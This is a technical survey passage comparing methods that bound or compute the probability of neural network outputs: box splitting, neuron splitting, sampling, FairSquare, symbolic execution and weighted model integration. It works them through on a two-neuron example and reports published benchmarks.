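Enumeration computes an integral for every activation region, even where the answer is obvious. In the two-neuron network on the unit square, f is at most 1/2 on the whole left half, so all of that half counts towards P(f ≤ 1/2), regardless of the three activation regions that meet there. Methods based on bounds can ignore the division into regions in such places, and sampling does not use the geometry at all.

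### Splitting boxes

Branch and bound starts with a box that contains all the inputs and computes lower and upper bounds on the network's output over that box. If the bounds show that every output lies in the output set, the algorithm adds the box's probability to the lower bound on the answer, which starts at 0. If they show that no output does, it subtracts the box's probability from the upper bound on the answer, which starts at 1. Otherwise, it splits the box and computes output bounds for each part. The two bounds on the answer are valid at every stage, so a user can stop at any time. As with the boxes of Goubault and Putot, the algorithm doesn't need to integrate over polytopes.

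How soon a box is decided depends on the bounds. Interval arithmetic bounds each neuron separately. Linear bound propagation, such as the widely used CROWN, keeps bounds that are linear functions of the inputs. Where a neuron may be on or off, this method encloses the ReLU in the same triangle of lines as the approximate star sets do.

As shown earlier, cutting the unit square into four settles the two left-hand squares and leaves the two right-hand ones undecided, so P(f ≤ 1/2) is between 1/2 and 1. For the next round, cut the lower right square into four boxes of side 1/4:

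- On [3/4, 1] × [1/4, 1/2], both neurons are on and f = 2x₁ − 1, which is at least 1/2. (Interval arithmetic gives only 1/4 as a lower bound, because it ignores that x₂ raises one term and lowers the other.)
- On [3/4, 1] × [0, 1/4], f is at least x₁ − x₂, which is at least 1/2.
- On [1/2, 3/4] × [0, 1/4], f = x₁ − x₂ ranges from 1/4 to 3/4, so the box stays undecided.
- On [1/2, 3/4] × [1/4, 1/2], f never exceeds 1/2, but the linear upper bound is 5/8, so this box stays undecided too.

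An output of exactly 1/2 has probability zero, so the first two boxes count as above 1/2. The upper right square is a mirror image and gives the same result. Further rounds split only the undecided boxes.

| Round | Side of the smallest boxes | Probability shown to be at most 1/2 | Probability shown to be above 1/2 | Undecided | Bounds on P(f ≤ 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.500 to 1.000 |
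| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.500 to 0.750 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 5/8 | 9/32 | 3/32 | 0.625 to 0.719 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 85/128 | 19/64 | 5/128 | 0.664 to 0.703 |

The bounds converge to 11/16 = 0.6875 but never reach it, because some boxes always straddle the slanted parts of the line f = 1/2. Each later round roughly halves the undecided probability and roughly doubles the number of undecided boxes. Narrowing the interval to less than one millionth takes 19 rounds and leaves about 262,000 undecided boxes, while enumeration gets the exact probability from four triangles.

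More inputs make this worse. With d inputs, the boundary of the output set usually has dimension d − 1, so halving the side length of the boxes halves the undecided probability but multiplies the number of boxes along the boundary by 2ᵈ⁻¹. One more correct decimal digit takes about 10 times as many boxes with two inputs, 10,000 times as many with five and 100 million times as many with nine.

### The algorithm of Boetius, Leue and Sutter

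*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius et al., ICML 2025) turns this scheme into a general verifier. In each step, the program takes a batch of the most probable undecided boxes, bounds the network on all of them in parallel with CROWN, and cuts each still-undecided box in half along one input. It chooses the input by trying every possible cut with interval arithmetic and picking the most promising.

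The program handles an unbounded input by cutting it at 0, then at 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. For a standard normal input, the tail beyond 8 has a probability below 10⁻¹⁵. A correlated Gaussian vector is an affine map of independent standard normal variables, so the program adds that map to the network as an extra first layer and splits boxes of the independent variables. The program also accepts categorical and integer inputs, which it splits by value.

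A requirement can combine several probabilities. In the credit example, suppose the bounds place the approval rate for disadvantaged people between 0.40 and 0.44 and the rate for advantaged people between 0.48 and 0.50. The ratio is then at least 0.40/0.50 = 0.8, which meets the required minimum even though neither rate is known exactly.

Boetius and colleagues prove that the algorithm is sound, meaning that its verdicts are correct whenever the bounds on the network are valid. They also prove that it is complete, meaning that it reaches a verdict in finite time, under these conditions:

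- The bounds on the output converge to the true value as a box shrinks to a point. Interval arithmetic and CROWN both have this property.
- The algorithm eventually splits every input that can still vary and eventually selects every box with positive probability.
- The boundary of the output set has probability zero.
- The requirement does not hold with exact equality.

The third condition excludes some atoms. For the event f ≤ 0, for example, the two-neuron network's output is exactly on the boundary for a quarter of all inputs, so the theorem does not apply. The algorithm would still converge here, because both neurons are off in every box inside the left triangle and the upper bound there is exactly 0. The theorem also does not cover the splitting rule used in the experiments, since that rule may go forever without splitting along some input dimension. Periodically cutting the longest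 side of the box fixes this, with comparable speed. The implementation does not control rounding errors.

The first benchmark comes from FairSquare, an earlier fairness verifier that also splits the input space into boxes. Its networks have two or three inputs and one or two hidden neurons. On the problems both programs solved, the new algorithm took a median of 4 seconds, compared with 44 for FairSquare. The new algorithm also solved four more problems within the 15-minute limit.

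Boetius and colleagues bounded the rate at which ACAS Xu networks violate property 2 under uniformly distributed inputs. ProVe_SLR, the exact method in the comparison, counts violations on a finite grid of inputs, so its splitting eventually ends.

| Network | Bounds after 10 s | After 1 min | After 1 h | Exact rate (ProVe_SLR) | Time for the exact rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-3 | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% | 1.43% | 8 h 46 min |
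| 4-9 | 0.00% to 3.31% | 0.00% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% | 0.15% | 12 h 21 min |
| 5-8 | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% | 2.20% | 4 h 35 min |

The times for the exact method come from a faster machine than the bounds, which were computed on a desktop without a graphics card. These times cannot be compared with the ProbStar results, which assume Gaussian inputs and cover other networks. The bounds are about three percentage points apart after ten seconds and still 0.2 to 0.6 points apart after an hour, as one would expect with five inputs.

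A second ACAS Xu experiment comes closer to comparing the box algorithm with region enumeration. SpaceScanner, a tool from 2020, divides the input space into polytopes by following the network's execution paths. Its test varies two of the five inputs by up to 5 per cent of their range and computes the probability of each of the five advisories. SpaceScanner took 33 minutes per problem on average, and the box algorithm took 21 seconds on slower hardware. However, the reference inputs differ because the original data are not public.

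Boetius and colleagues also built a harder benchmark, MiniACSIncome, which uses census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The program settled the fairness question in under half an hour with one to seven variables, but ran out of time after an hour with eight. All the variables are discrete, so one can also evaluate the network at every combination of values. Doing so was faster for up to three variables, but eight variables have 2.4 billion combinations.

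Making the networks larger hardly changed the running time. The largest had four variables and a single layer of 10,000 neurons. Even if each variable takes up only one input, such a layer can have 4 · 10¹⁴ regions, far too many to enumerate. The number of boxes the algorithm needs depends mainly on the decision boundary. The larger networks predicted no better than the small ones, so their boundaries were probably no more complicated.

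### Splitting on neurons

Boxes are easy to integrate over but fit slanted boundaries badly. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) instead splits on whether a neuron is on or off. Each piece then contains the inputs for which certain neurons are on and certain others are off, so it is a union of activation regions. If the algorithm fixes the state of every neuron, each piece is a single region and the computation becomes a full enumeration, but it can often stop much earlier.

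The linear bounds apply to the whole piece. In the two-neuron network, before any split, the upper lines of the two ReLUs add up to x₁ + 1/2, and the lower lines h₁ and h₂ add up to 2x₁ − 1. The upper bound guarantees an output of at most 1/2 only where x₁ + 1/2 ≤ 1/2, which has probability 0. The lower bound allows such an output only where 2x₁ − 1 ≤ 1/2, which has probability 3/4. So P(f ≤ 1/2) is between 0 and 3/4.

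We now split on the first neuron. Where it is off, f is ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the same reasoning gives bounds of 1/4 and 7/16. Where it is on, the bounds are 1/12 and 9/32. Adding the bounds shows that the probability is between 1/3 and 23/32. Splitting both pieces on the second neuron produces the four triangles and the exact value.

For a ReLU network, this process always ends, because there are finitely many neurons and the bounds on a piece are exact once all its neurons are fixed. If the probabilities of the pieces are also exact, the process can therefore settle the case of exact equality, which box splitting cannot.

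In the experiments they are not. The pieces are polytopes or lie between polytopes, and Boetius and colleagues had avoided splitting on neurons because such pieces are expensive to integrate over. Wang and Tsiotras estimate each probability from 100,000 random samples. They then use Bernstein's inequality to compute the confidence of the verdict. If the estimated lower bound exceeds the required probability by ε, the confidence is at least

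1 − exp(−Nε² / (2V + 2ε/3)),

where N = 100,000 and V is the sum of p(1 − p) over the pieces' probabilities p. With a single piece of probability 0.96 and a requirement of 0.95, the chance of error is negligible. If the same 0.96 is spread over very many pieces, the confidence is only about 99.4 per cent.

The program's target confidence is 99.99 per cent, which it reached in over 99.5 per cent of the problems it solved. These figures are slightly optimistic because the calculation uses estimates in place of the unknown p and does not account for the program's repeated checks, which let it stop when the estimates are favourable.

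Wang and Tsiotras test whether a network has at least a 0.95 probability of keeping its classification under small Gaussian noise. The table gives the share of problems that each method decided within two minutes on some of their benchmarks. PROVEN, a method from 2019, applies linear bounds once, without splitting. One version of BaB-prob splits neurons layer by layer, starting with the first. The other scores each neuron by how much splitting it is likely to improve the bounds.

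| Benchmark | Inputs | PROVEN | Boxes (Boetius and colleagues) | BaB-prob, layer order | BaB-prob, scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% | 48% |
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 20% | 100% | 95% | 82% |
| Cersyve (control tasks) | 2–5 | 0% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| SafeNLP (text) | 30 | 35% | 42% | 99% | 99.8% |
| ReLUSplitter (MNIST) | 784 | 19% | 19% | 100% | 96% |
| CORA (images) | 784–3,072 | 19% | 17% | 59% | 34% |
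| CIFAR-100 (images) | 3,072 | 49% | 7% | 52% | 57% |

The box algorithm does better on two of the three benchmarks with at most five inputs, and neuron splitting does better on all the others. With small noise around one image, most neurons never change state, so few need splitting even though all 784 inputs vary. The comparison may be unfair to the box algorithm, which ran with batches of only 4 or 8 boxes although it is designed for large ones. Even with larger batches, it would probably still do worse on problems with hundreds of inputs.

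### Cutting near the boundary

The probabilistic hulls of Li and colleagues are boxes too, aligned with the axes of the Gaussian input distribution. The difference lies in where the cuts go. For the most probable undecided box, the program

1. runs random inputs from the box through the network,
2. if it finds both safe and unsafe outputs, draws more inputs and keeps mainly those whose outputs are close to the boundary of the safe set,
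3. fits a regression tree, which cuts the box repeatedly, one input at a time, so that the outputs within each part are as similar as possible,
4. checks each part with CROWN and files it as safe, unsafe or undecided.

The samples only suggest cuts. CROWN makes every decision, so the final interval is guaranteed up to rounding. (The printed rule for keeping samples would retain only one or two from each batch, however large, so the formula probably lacks a scale factor.)

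Li and colleagues also tested nine imitations of ACAS Xu networks with tanh activations, which have no linear regions to enumerate. Their program stopped after 60 to 1,339 seconds with intervals 0.014 to 0.078 wide. Ordinary box splitting reached the 1,800-second limit on seven of the nine, and its intervals were 0.016 to 0.232 wide. This baseline always cuts the longest side, so the test does not show that regression trees beat the better splitting rule of Boetius and colleagues. Li and colleagues also tuned their settings on one of the ACAS Xu networks in the benchmark, trying 250 combinations.

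### Deciding a threshold or computing the value

Many requirements ask only whether a probability is above or below some limit. In the box-splitting example, the upper bound after round 2 is 0.75, which is enough to show that P(f ≤ 1/2) is not at least 0.8. A limit of 0.6 takes three rounds to decide and a limit of 0.68 takes six, while a limit of exactly 11/16 can't be decided in any number of rounds. The amount of computation needed depends on the distance between the limit and the true value, which is unknown in advance.

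The sources appear to contradict each other on ordinary box splitting because they tested it on different tasks. Li and colleagues report that it solves none of their nine ACAS Xu problems within two hours, while in the tests by Wang and Tsiotras it decides 92 per cent of the ACAS Xu problems within two minutes. Wang and Tsiotras only needed to compare a probability with 0.95. Li and colleagues required splitting to continue until no undecided box had a probability above 10⁻⁵, whether or not the extra precision mattered. The splitting rules and input distributions also differed.

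In the worst case, deciding whether a probability exceeds a threshold is no easier than computing the probability. Each decision can halve the interval that contains the probability, so twenty decisions locate it to within one millionth. An algorithm that made every such decision quickly would therefore also compute the probability quickly, contrary to the hardness results.

### Why not just sample?

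All these methods compete with a much simpler one, which draws n independent random inputs, runs the network on each and reports the fraction p̂ whose outputs lie in the output set. Hoeffding's inequality states that

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

For an error of at most 0.01 with 99.9 per cent confidence, n must be at least ln(2000)/(2 · 0.01²), or about 38,000. The formula does not depend on the number of inputs, neurons or regions, and it holds for any network and any input distribution that one can sample.

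Sampling can give an interval of similar width much faster, which is a serious objection to most of the results above. An hour of box splitting on ACAS Xu network 4-3 bounds the probability within an interval 0.63 percentage points wide. Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval of about that width, at 99.9 per cent confidence, from about 420,000 samples. At the speed of the ACAS Xu simulation for the ProbStar experiments, those samples would take about ten seconds.

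The objection applies even more strongly to BaB-prob as tested. BaB-prob uses 100,000 random inputs for a single probability. Running the network itself on that many inputs gives an error of at most 0.0062 with 99.9 per cent confidence, which is enough to tell whether most probabilities are above or below 0.95. Wang and Tsiotras themselves check their method against ordinary sampling on small networks. Splitting on neurons offers a stronger guarantee than sampling only when the integrals are also computed with guaranteed bounds.

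### Failures too rare to sample

Estimating a very small probability takes many samples. With Hoeffding's inequality, an error of 10⁻⁹ would take about 4 · 10¹⁸. Far fewer are needed to show that a failure probability is below 10⁻⁹, provided that none of the samples fails. If the failure probability were 10⁻⁹ or more, n samples would all succeed with a probability of at most (1 − 10⁻⁹)ⁿ, which falls below 0.001 when n is about 6.9 billion.

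For a small network, even 6.9 billion samples are feasible. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights, so the test needs about 1.8 · 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations. A graphics card that sustains 10¹³ operations per second would finish in 18 seconds. But the number of samples is inversely proportional to the limit, and a network will pass reliably only if it is much safer than required. A network with a true failure probability of 5 · 10⁻¹⁰, half the limit, passes only 3 per cent of the time, and one at a tenth of the limit passes half the time.

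Bounds can be far more efficient than sampling in this situation. Suppose that the two inputs of the two-neuron network are independent Gaussian variables with mean 1/2 and standard deviation 1/24, and that outputs above 1/2 are failures. Nearly all failures have x₁ above 3/4, which is six standard deviations from the mean, so the failure probability is 9.87 · 10⁻¹⁰, just below a limit of one in a billion. About seven of 6.9 billion samples would be failures, and showing by sampling that the probability is below the limit would take roughly 50 trillion samples. Box splitting proves it in five rounds with 92 boxes, because the boxes still undecided have a total probability of about 10⁻¹⁴. Enumeration still needs the same four regions, with integrals accurate enough to distinguish the probability from the limit.

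Sampling in stages, as for Gaussian polytopes, also works for very small probabilities, but the estimate leaves out any failure region that none of the early stages finds.

The methods also give different kinds of guarantee. A sampling procedure with 99.9 per cent confidence produces a false bound in up to one run in a thousand, which is a million times the failure probability of 10⁻⁹ that the bound is meant to establish. Reducing the chance of a false bound to one in a billion only triples the sample, to about 21 billion. A certified enumeration, with guaranteed bounds on its integrals and rounding errors, has no such chance of error, and neither does box splitting if its rounding errors are also bounded. An enumeration does have a chance of error if it estimates its Gaussian integrals by Genz's method.

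### Sampling to find the safe inputs

A sampled probability does not show which inputs fail. Some methods approximate the preimage of a given set of outputs, which is the set of inputs that produce them, with boxes that they check by sampling. One such method, ε-ProVe, published by Luca Marzari and others in 2024, draws random inputs from a box and accepts the box as safe if their outputs are safe. Otherwise it splits the box, down to a minimum size ε.

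The guarantee for one box follows from the argument for rare failures. If less than a fraction R of the box were safe, the probability that n random inputs were all safe would be below Rⁿ. If about 3,450 samples are all safe, we can therefore be 99.9 per cent confident that at least 99.8 per cent of the box is safe. The same confidence in a thousand boxes at once requires about 6,900 samples per box. An accepted box may still contain some unsafe inputs, so a user who needs every input to be safe has to check the box with a bound such as CROWN's.

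On ACAS Xu, Boetius and colleagues compared ε-ProVe's upper bounds on the violation rate, which hold with 99.9 per cent confidence, with their own guaranteed bounds. For network 4-3, ε-ProVe reached 3.61 per cent in 65 seconds, while the guaranteed bound reached 2.92 per cent in 10. For network 4-9, ε-ProVe reached 0.73 per cent in 20 seconds, while the guaranteed bound was 1.55 per cent after a minute. The guaranteed bound was both tighter and faster in 13 of 36 comparisons. Plain sampling would estimate the rate more accurately than either method, but it would not produce a list of safe boxes.

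### Inputs, regions and mass near the boundary

Enumeration is hard to improve on when there are one or two random inputs, a few hundred regions and a polynomial density, as in the Iris example. Sampling would need about 4 · 10¹² inputs for an error of one millionth, and boxes are competitive only if a few correct digits are enough.

A wide network with few inputs can have an enormous number of regions even when the boundary of the output set is simple. Boxes are then the better choice, as in the census example with 10,000 neurons. They also suit activation functions such as tanh. With more than about five random inputs, there are usually too many boxes along the boundary for the method to be practical, unless very little probability lies there. In the two-neuron example, the boxes left after round 3 have a total probability of 0.094 when the inputs are uniform, but less than 4 · 10⁻⁶ when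 the inputs are concentrated around the centre with standard deviation 1/24.

Splitting on neurons extends the range to tens or hundreds of input dimensions if the noise is small enough to leave most neurons in one state, but the method must then integrate accurately over the pieces, which is difficult in so many dimensions. For an image classifier with large noise, there are too many regions to list and too many boxes to split, so only sampling is practical. Sampling is also the sensible first step in every other case, because a few thousand random inputs show whether the probability is near the limit.

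## A network inside a probabilistic program

In most of the problems so far, random inputs went directly into the network. Often, though, the network is one step in a longer program that draws random values, computes the network's inputs from them and acts on its output. If the program's other steps are affine maps and branches on linear inequalities, the whole program also divides the space of random values into polytopes. The probability of any outcome is again the sum of the probabilities of the polytopes that lead to it.

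### A hiring rule and a population

FairSquare, the fairness verifier that Boetius and colleagues used as a baseline, works on two programs. A population model generates random applicants, and a decision program, such as a small network or a decision tree, chooses whom to hire. Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2017), in *FairSquare*, explain the method with a population of three Gaussian variables:

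- Ethnicity is a number with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. Applicants above 10 belong to the minority.
- College rank has mean 25 and standard deviation 10, and lower is better. Minority applicants get 5 added to their rank.
- Years of experience have mean 10 and standard deviation 5.

The decision program hires anyone whose rank is at most 5 or whose experience minus rank exceeds −5. It never reads the applicant's ethnicity. The hiring rate for the minority must be more than 0.9 times the rate for everyone else.

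FairSquare turns both programs into one logical formula. Each assignment becomes an equation, with a new name for the variable whenever its value changes, and each "if" becomes a pair of implications. For example, rank′ = rank + 5 if ethnicity > 10, and rank′ = rank otherwise. A ReLU neuron has the same form, with y = h if h > 0 and y = 0 otherwise. FairSquare then adds the event of interest, such as "hired and not in the minority", and eliminates every variable that the program does not draw at random.

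The result is a combination of linear inequalities in three random numbers. The points that satisfy it form a region in three-dimensional space, and the event's probability is that region's volume weighted by the input density.

This example is small enough to check by hand. The rule hires 18.6 per cent of the majority and 9.0 per cent of the minority, a ratio of 0.48, so it fails. If experience counts five times as much, the ratio rises to 0.95 and the rule passes. FairSquare gives the same result in both cases.

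The example also shows why the joint distribution matters. The original rule hires about 17 per cent of all applicants, and about 16 per cent of applicants belong to the minority. A method that kept only these two figures would have to treat hiring and ethnicity as independent, which gives a ratio of exactly 1. In fact they are dependent, because ethnicity affects college rank. Enumeration keeps this dependence because each piece is a set of random values that determine the ethnicity, rank and decision together.

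### Boxes from a logical solver

FairSquare approximates the weighted volume with boxes. Its random variables are independent, so a box's probability is again a simple product. It uses an SMT solver to find the corners of a box that lies entirely inside the region, rather than halving boxes until they are decided, as branch and bound does. An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver is a program that looks for numbers satisfying a logical formula with arithmetic. FairSquare adds the box's probability to the lower bound, excludes the box and searches again. Doing the same for the negated formula gives the upper bound.

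For the two-neuron network with uniform inputs and the event f ≤ 1/2, if the solver always finds the largest remaining box, the first box inside the region is the left half of the square, with probability 1/2. The next is [1/2, 3/4] × [1/4, 3/4], with probability 1/8. The first box outside the region is [3/4, 1] × [0, 1], with probability 1/4. These three boxes bound the probability of the event between 0.625 and 0.75. Four more boxes, each with probability 1/64, narrow the bounds to 0.656 and 0.719.

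A real solver may return a tiny box or one far out in the tail of a Gaussian. FairSquare therefore approximates each density with a rough step function and requires every side of the box to have at least a minimum probability under that approximation. It lowers the minimum when no such box is left. It also stretches each box as far as the region allows. The step functions only guide the search, and the probabilities are computed from the true distribution functions and rounded down, so the bounds remain valid. Albarghouthi and colleagues prove that the bounds converge to the exact value.

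The tests paired each of 13 classifiers with three population models learned from census data. A classifier had to predict high incomes for women at more than 0.85 times the rate for men. FairSquare settled 32 of the 39 problems within 15 minutes each. Only three of the classifiers were ReLU networks, each with one hidden layer. The times below include variable elimination. A Bayesian network here is a population model in which some variables depend on others.

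| Network | Independent variables | Bayesian network | Bayesian network with an added inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs, 1 hidden neuron | fair, 22 s | fair, 460 s | fair, 140 s |
| 2 inputs, 2 hidden neurons | fair, 30 s | fair, 244 s | fair, 252 s |
| 3 inputs, 2 hidden neurons | no verdict | no verdict | no verdict |

For the network with three inputs and independent variables, the bounds on the ratio after 15 minutes were 0.03 and 674.7. *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the largest network FairSquare has been shown to handle has two hidden neurons. Slanted boundaries are the obstacle, as with other box methods, and each solver search takes time. The number of activation regions is not the obstacle, since a network with two hidden neurons has at most four.

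In *Quantifying Program Bias* (2017), the preprint of the same work, Albarghouthi and colleagues also tried PSI, a tool that computes the distributions of a program's variables symbolically. PSI handled most of the decision trees, which compare one variable at a time with a constant, but inequalities between several variables, as in a network, often led to integrals without a closed form.

### Following execution paths

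Symbolic execution keeps the polytopes instead of filling them with boxes. It runs a program with symbols in place of numbers and records the condition at each branch. The conditions along a path define the set of random values for which the program takes that path. In the hiring example, the population model has two paths and the decision program has three, so the combined program has six. In a ReLU network, each neuron is a branch, so a path is an activation pattern and its conditions are the inequalities that define the activation region.

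*Probabilistic symbolic analysis of neural networks* (Converse, Filieri and colleagues, 2020) finds the paths by running the network on concrete inputs. Its tool, SpaceScanner, collects the constraints that describe the network's response to each input and rejects later inputs that produce a response it has already recorded. It then computes guaranteed bounds on the probability of the paths found so far. As with any partial list of regions, this gives an interval for the answer.

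If the concrete inputs are sampled from the input density, probable paths tend to appear first, which narrows the interval quickly. A path with probability one in a million takes about a million runs to appear on average. Until then the interval may be too wide to confirm a strict limit.

### Weighted model integration

Weighted model integration generalises these sums to programs that mix true-or-false variables with real numbers. It requires a formula Δ, built from Boolean variables and linear inequalities, and a non-negative weight function w. A truth assignment μ fixes every Boolean variable and every inequality as true or false. Its weighted model integral, as Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani (2024), in *Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration*, define it, is

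WMI(Δ, w) = Σ_μ ∫ w_μ(x) dx.

The sum runs over the assignments μ that make Δ true and that some real numbers x can satisfy. Each integral is over the polytope of points x that satisfy μ, and w_μ is the weight function with the truth values of μ filled in.

For the two-neuron network, the formula joins these conditions with "and":

- 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1
- h₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 1 and h₂ = x₁ − x₂
- y₁ = h₁ if h₁ > 0, and y₁ = 0 otherwise
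- y₂ = h₂ if h₂ > 0, and y₂ = 0 otherwise
- f = y₁ + y₂

The weight is 1 because the inputs are uniform. The query adds the inequality f ≤ 1/2. When it holds, h₁ > 0 and h₂ > 0 can each be true or false, which leaves four assignments. Their areas are 4/16, 3/16, 3/16 and 1/16, which sum to 11/16, as before.

Now add a Boolean variable. Suppose that the first sensor fails with probability 1/10 and that a failed sensor always reports 1. Let B mean "the sensor has failed", with weight 1/10 if B is true and 9/10 if it is false. In the equations for h₁ and h₂, replace x₁ with u, where u = 1 if B is true and u = x₁ otherwise. With a failed sensor, the output is x₂ + (1 − x₂) = 1 whatever x₂ is. The probability of an output above 1/2 is therefore

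9/10 · 5/16 + 1/10 = 61/160.

### Conditional probabilities

If the program reports an output above 1/2, how likely is it that the sensor has failed? A conditional probability is a ratio of two weighted model integrals:

P(Γ | Δ) = WMI(Γ and Δ, w) / WMI(Δ, w).

Here Γ is the failure and Δ is the network formula together with f > 1/2, so the answer is (1/10)/(61/160) = 16/61, or about 0.26. The condition can involve the inputs, the network's output or both, if it consists of linear inequalities and has positive probability. It only adds a few inequalities to each piece. The weights don't have to add up to 1, because any constant factor cancels in the ratio.

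An exact reading such as f = 0.3 has probability zero, so both integrals are 0 and the ratio is undefined. Conditioning on such a reading requires the output density along the line f = 0.3, as in Piecewise Linear Transformation. If the integrals are approximate, a rare condition also magnifies their errors. With a denominator of 10⁻⁸, an error of 10⁻⁹ in the numerator changes the answer by 0.1.

Rare conditions also make sampling slow. VeriFair, the sampling tool in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018), uses rejection sampling, which draws people from the whole population and discards those who do not meet the condition. For a group that makes up 1 per cent of the population, it keeps only about one draw in a hundred. Unlike FairSquare, VeriFair can give a wrong verdict, but in the paper's tests the permitted error was so low that it had essentially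 no effect.

### Experiments with neural networks and random forests

Morettin and colleagues propose weighted model integration as a single framework for verifying many kinds of machine-learning systems. Decision trees are nested "if" statements, so they and random forests, which combine many trees, fit into the same formulas as ReLU networks. The input density can also be a learned model. The experiments use a density estimation tree, which divides the space into boxes and assigns each a constant density.

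One experiment used an artificial population with three features: working hours, years of experience and hourly wage. A network with two hidden layers of eight neurons predicted with about 90 per cent accuracy whether a person earns more than $35,000 a year. The score should always rise with the hourly wage, but the exact calculation showed that, for the network trained on unbiased data, it did not do so in about 20 per cent of the input volume. In a second population, women had lower hourly wages on average. The score of the network trained on this population did rise with the hourly wage, but the network increasingly favoured men as its accuracy improved, even though sex was not one of its inputs.

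A larger test used a network with three inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons. For each of 100 test points, the verifier checked whether the probability that the prediction changed within a radius ε was below 0.1. It first computed bounds on every neuron and removed those that could not change state. The table gives the average time per point on a machine with 28 cores.

| Radius ε | All neurons kept | Fixed neurons removed |
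|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.9 s | 0.35 s |
| 0.05 | 84 s | 10 s |
| 0.1 | 276 s | 71 s |

At a radius of 0.2, the 72 points where no input changed the prediction took 100 seconds each on average, while the 12 points that exceeded the threshold took 84 minutes. Splitting the problem into up to 16 parts and stopping once the partial sum exceeded the threshold reduced the 84 minutes to 46.

These times are long for a network of 96 neurons, which is estimated to have about 147,000 regions over the whole input space when its weights are random. The learned density adds more pieces because every region has to be cut along the edges of the tree's boxes. For a limit as high as 0.1, a few thousand random samples would usually answer the question much faster.

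The framework can combine different models in one problem, unlike a verifier designed only for networks. Morettin and colleagues used this to compute the probability that the network and a forest of eight trees disagree near a given input. At a radius of 0.1, the computation took an average of 83 minutes for each point where this probability exceeded 10 per cent. Dividing the problem into parts reduced the average to about 51 minutes.

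They used only three inputs to limit the computation needed for integration, and they leave faster integration to future work. They also don't cover sequential systems, in which a model's earlier actions affect its later inputs.

### Overlapping pieces and approximate volumes

Weighted model integration requires splitting the solution set into pieces that do not overlap, and there may be far more of these than the shape of the set requires. *Efficient Volume Computation for SMT Formulas* (Shaw, Sarkar and Meel, 2025) describes a formula whose solutions form 7 overlapping polytopes but which existing methods split into 20,595 separate ones. The paper's tool, ttc, estimates the volume of the union from the overlapping polytopes.

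In the unit square, f exceeds 1/2 wherever at least one of the inequalities x₁ + x₂ > 3/2, x₁ − x₂ > 1/2 and x₁ > 3/4 holds. These inequalities define three polygons with areas 1/8, 1/8 and 1/4. The areas sum to 1/2, but the polygons overlap, so their union has area 5/16. To avoid counting overlaps twice, ttc processes the polytopes in turn while keeping a set of random points. For each new polytope, it deletes the stored points that lie inside, then draws new points throughout the polytope at the same density as before. Each part of an overlap therefore keeps only the points from the last polytope that covers it. At the end, the number of points divided by their density estimates the volume of the union.

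The estimate falls within a chosen relative error of the true value with a chosen probability. The tool solved 1,112 of 1,131 test problems, while the best earlier tool solved 145. Finding the polytopes can still take exponential time, as the earlier hardness result for relative errors suggests.

Shaw and colleagues treat only unweighted volume, so applying their method to a network requires uniform inputs on a bounded set. It also requires eliminating h₁, y₁ and the other computed variables first, because the equations that define them give the solution set a lower dimension than the space of all the variables, and therefore zero volume in that space.

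### Calling the network repeatedly

If a network has R regions, T calls to it can produce up to Rᵀ combined pieces, one for each sequence of activation patterns. Five calls to a network with 100 regions can therefore produce up to 10¹⁰ pieces. The tent map, which has two linear pieces, produced its million pieces this way after 20 applications. Fresh noise at each call also raises the dimension of every integral, so five calls with two new random inputs each require ten-dimensional integrals. The control systems that StarV analyses over time avoid this increase in dimension because only their initial state is random.

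If a program's calls to a network are independent, their activation regions don't have to be enumerated jointly, because the output probabilities multiply. For example, if a program calls the two-neuron network five times with new uniform inputs and passes nothing from one call to the next, the probability that all five outputs are at most 1/2 is (11/16)⁵, or about 0.154.

Suppose instead that x₁ is a property of the situation that stays the same across calls, while x₂ is sensor noise that changes at every call. For two calls, the random variables are x₁ and two values of x₂, and 14 of the 16 combined patterns occur. The probability that both outputs are at most 1/2 is 31/48, or 0.646, whereas multiplying the separate probabilities gives 0.473. For five calls, the probability that all outputs are at most 1/2 is 0.582, almost four times the 0.154 for independent calls. Repeating the measurement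 adds less information than independent calls would, because a low x₁ keeps every output low.

This case has a shortcut, since the calls are independent once x₁ is fixed. An output is then at most 1/2 with probability 1 if x₁ ≤ 1/2, with probability 2 − 2x₁ if x₁ is between 1/2 and 3/4, and with probability 0 above that. For T calls, the answer is

1/2 + ∫ (2 − 2x₁)ᵀ dx₁, for x₁ from 1/2 to 3/4.

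One integral in one dimension replaces up to 4ᵀ integrals in T + 1 dimensions. This is rarely possible in a control loop, because each call changes the state that the next call receives.

Some requirements involve two calls by definition. Individual fairness, for example, requires similar applicants to receive the same decision. Morettin and colleagues encode it by copying the whole formula with new variable names, which doubles the number of random variables and can square the number of pieces.

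### A verifier, a specification and a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a verifier check an AI system against a safety specification, using a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A ReLU network inside a probabilistic program is a small example of this. The rest of the program is the world model, a limit on the probability of some event is the specification, and enumeration with guaranteed integrals can serve as the verifier.

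The resulting probability is exact only for that world model and its input density. In the hiring example, the population model gives 2.3 per cent of applicants negative years of experience. It also assumes that minority applicants' colleges rank five places lower. If the gap is half a place, the same hiring rule's ratio rises from 0.48 to 0.94 and it passes.

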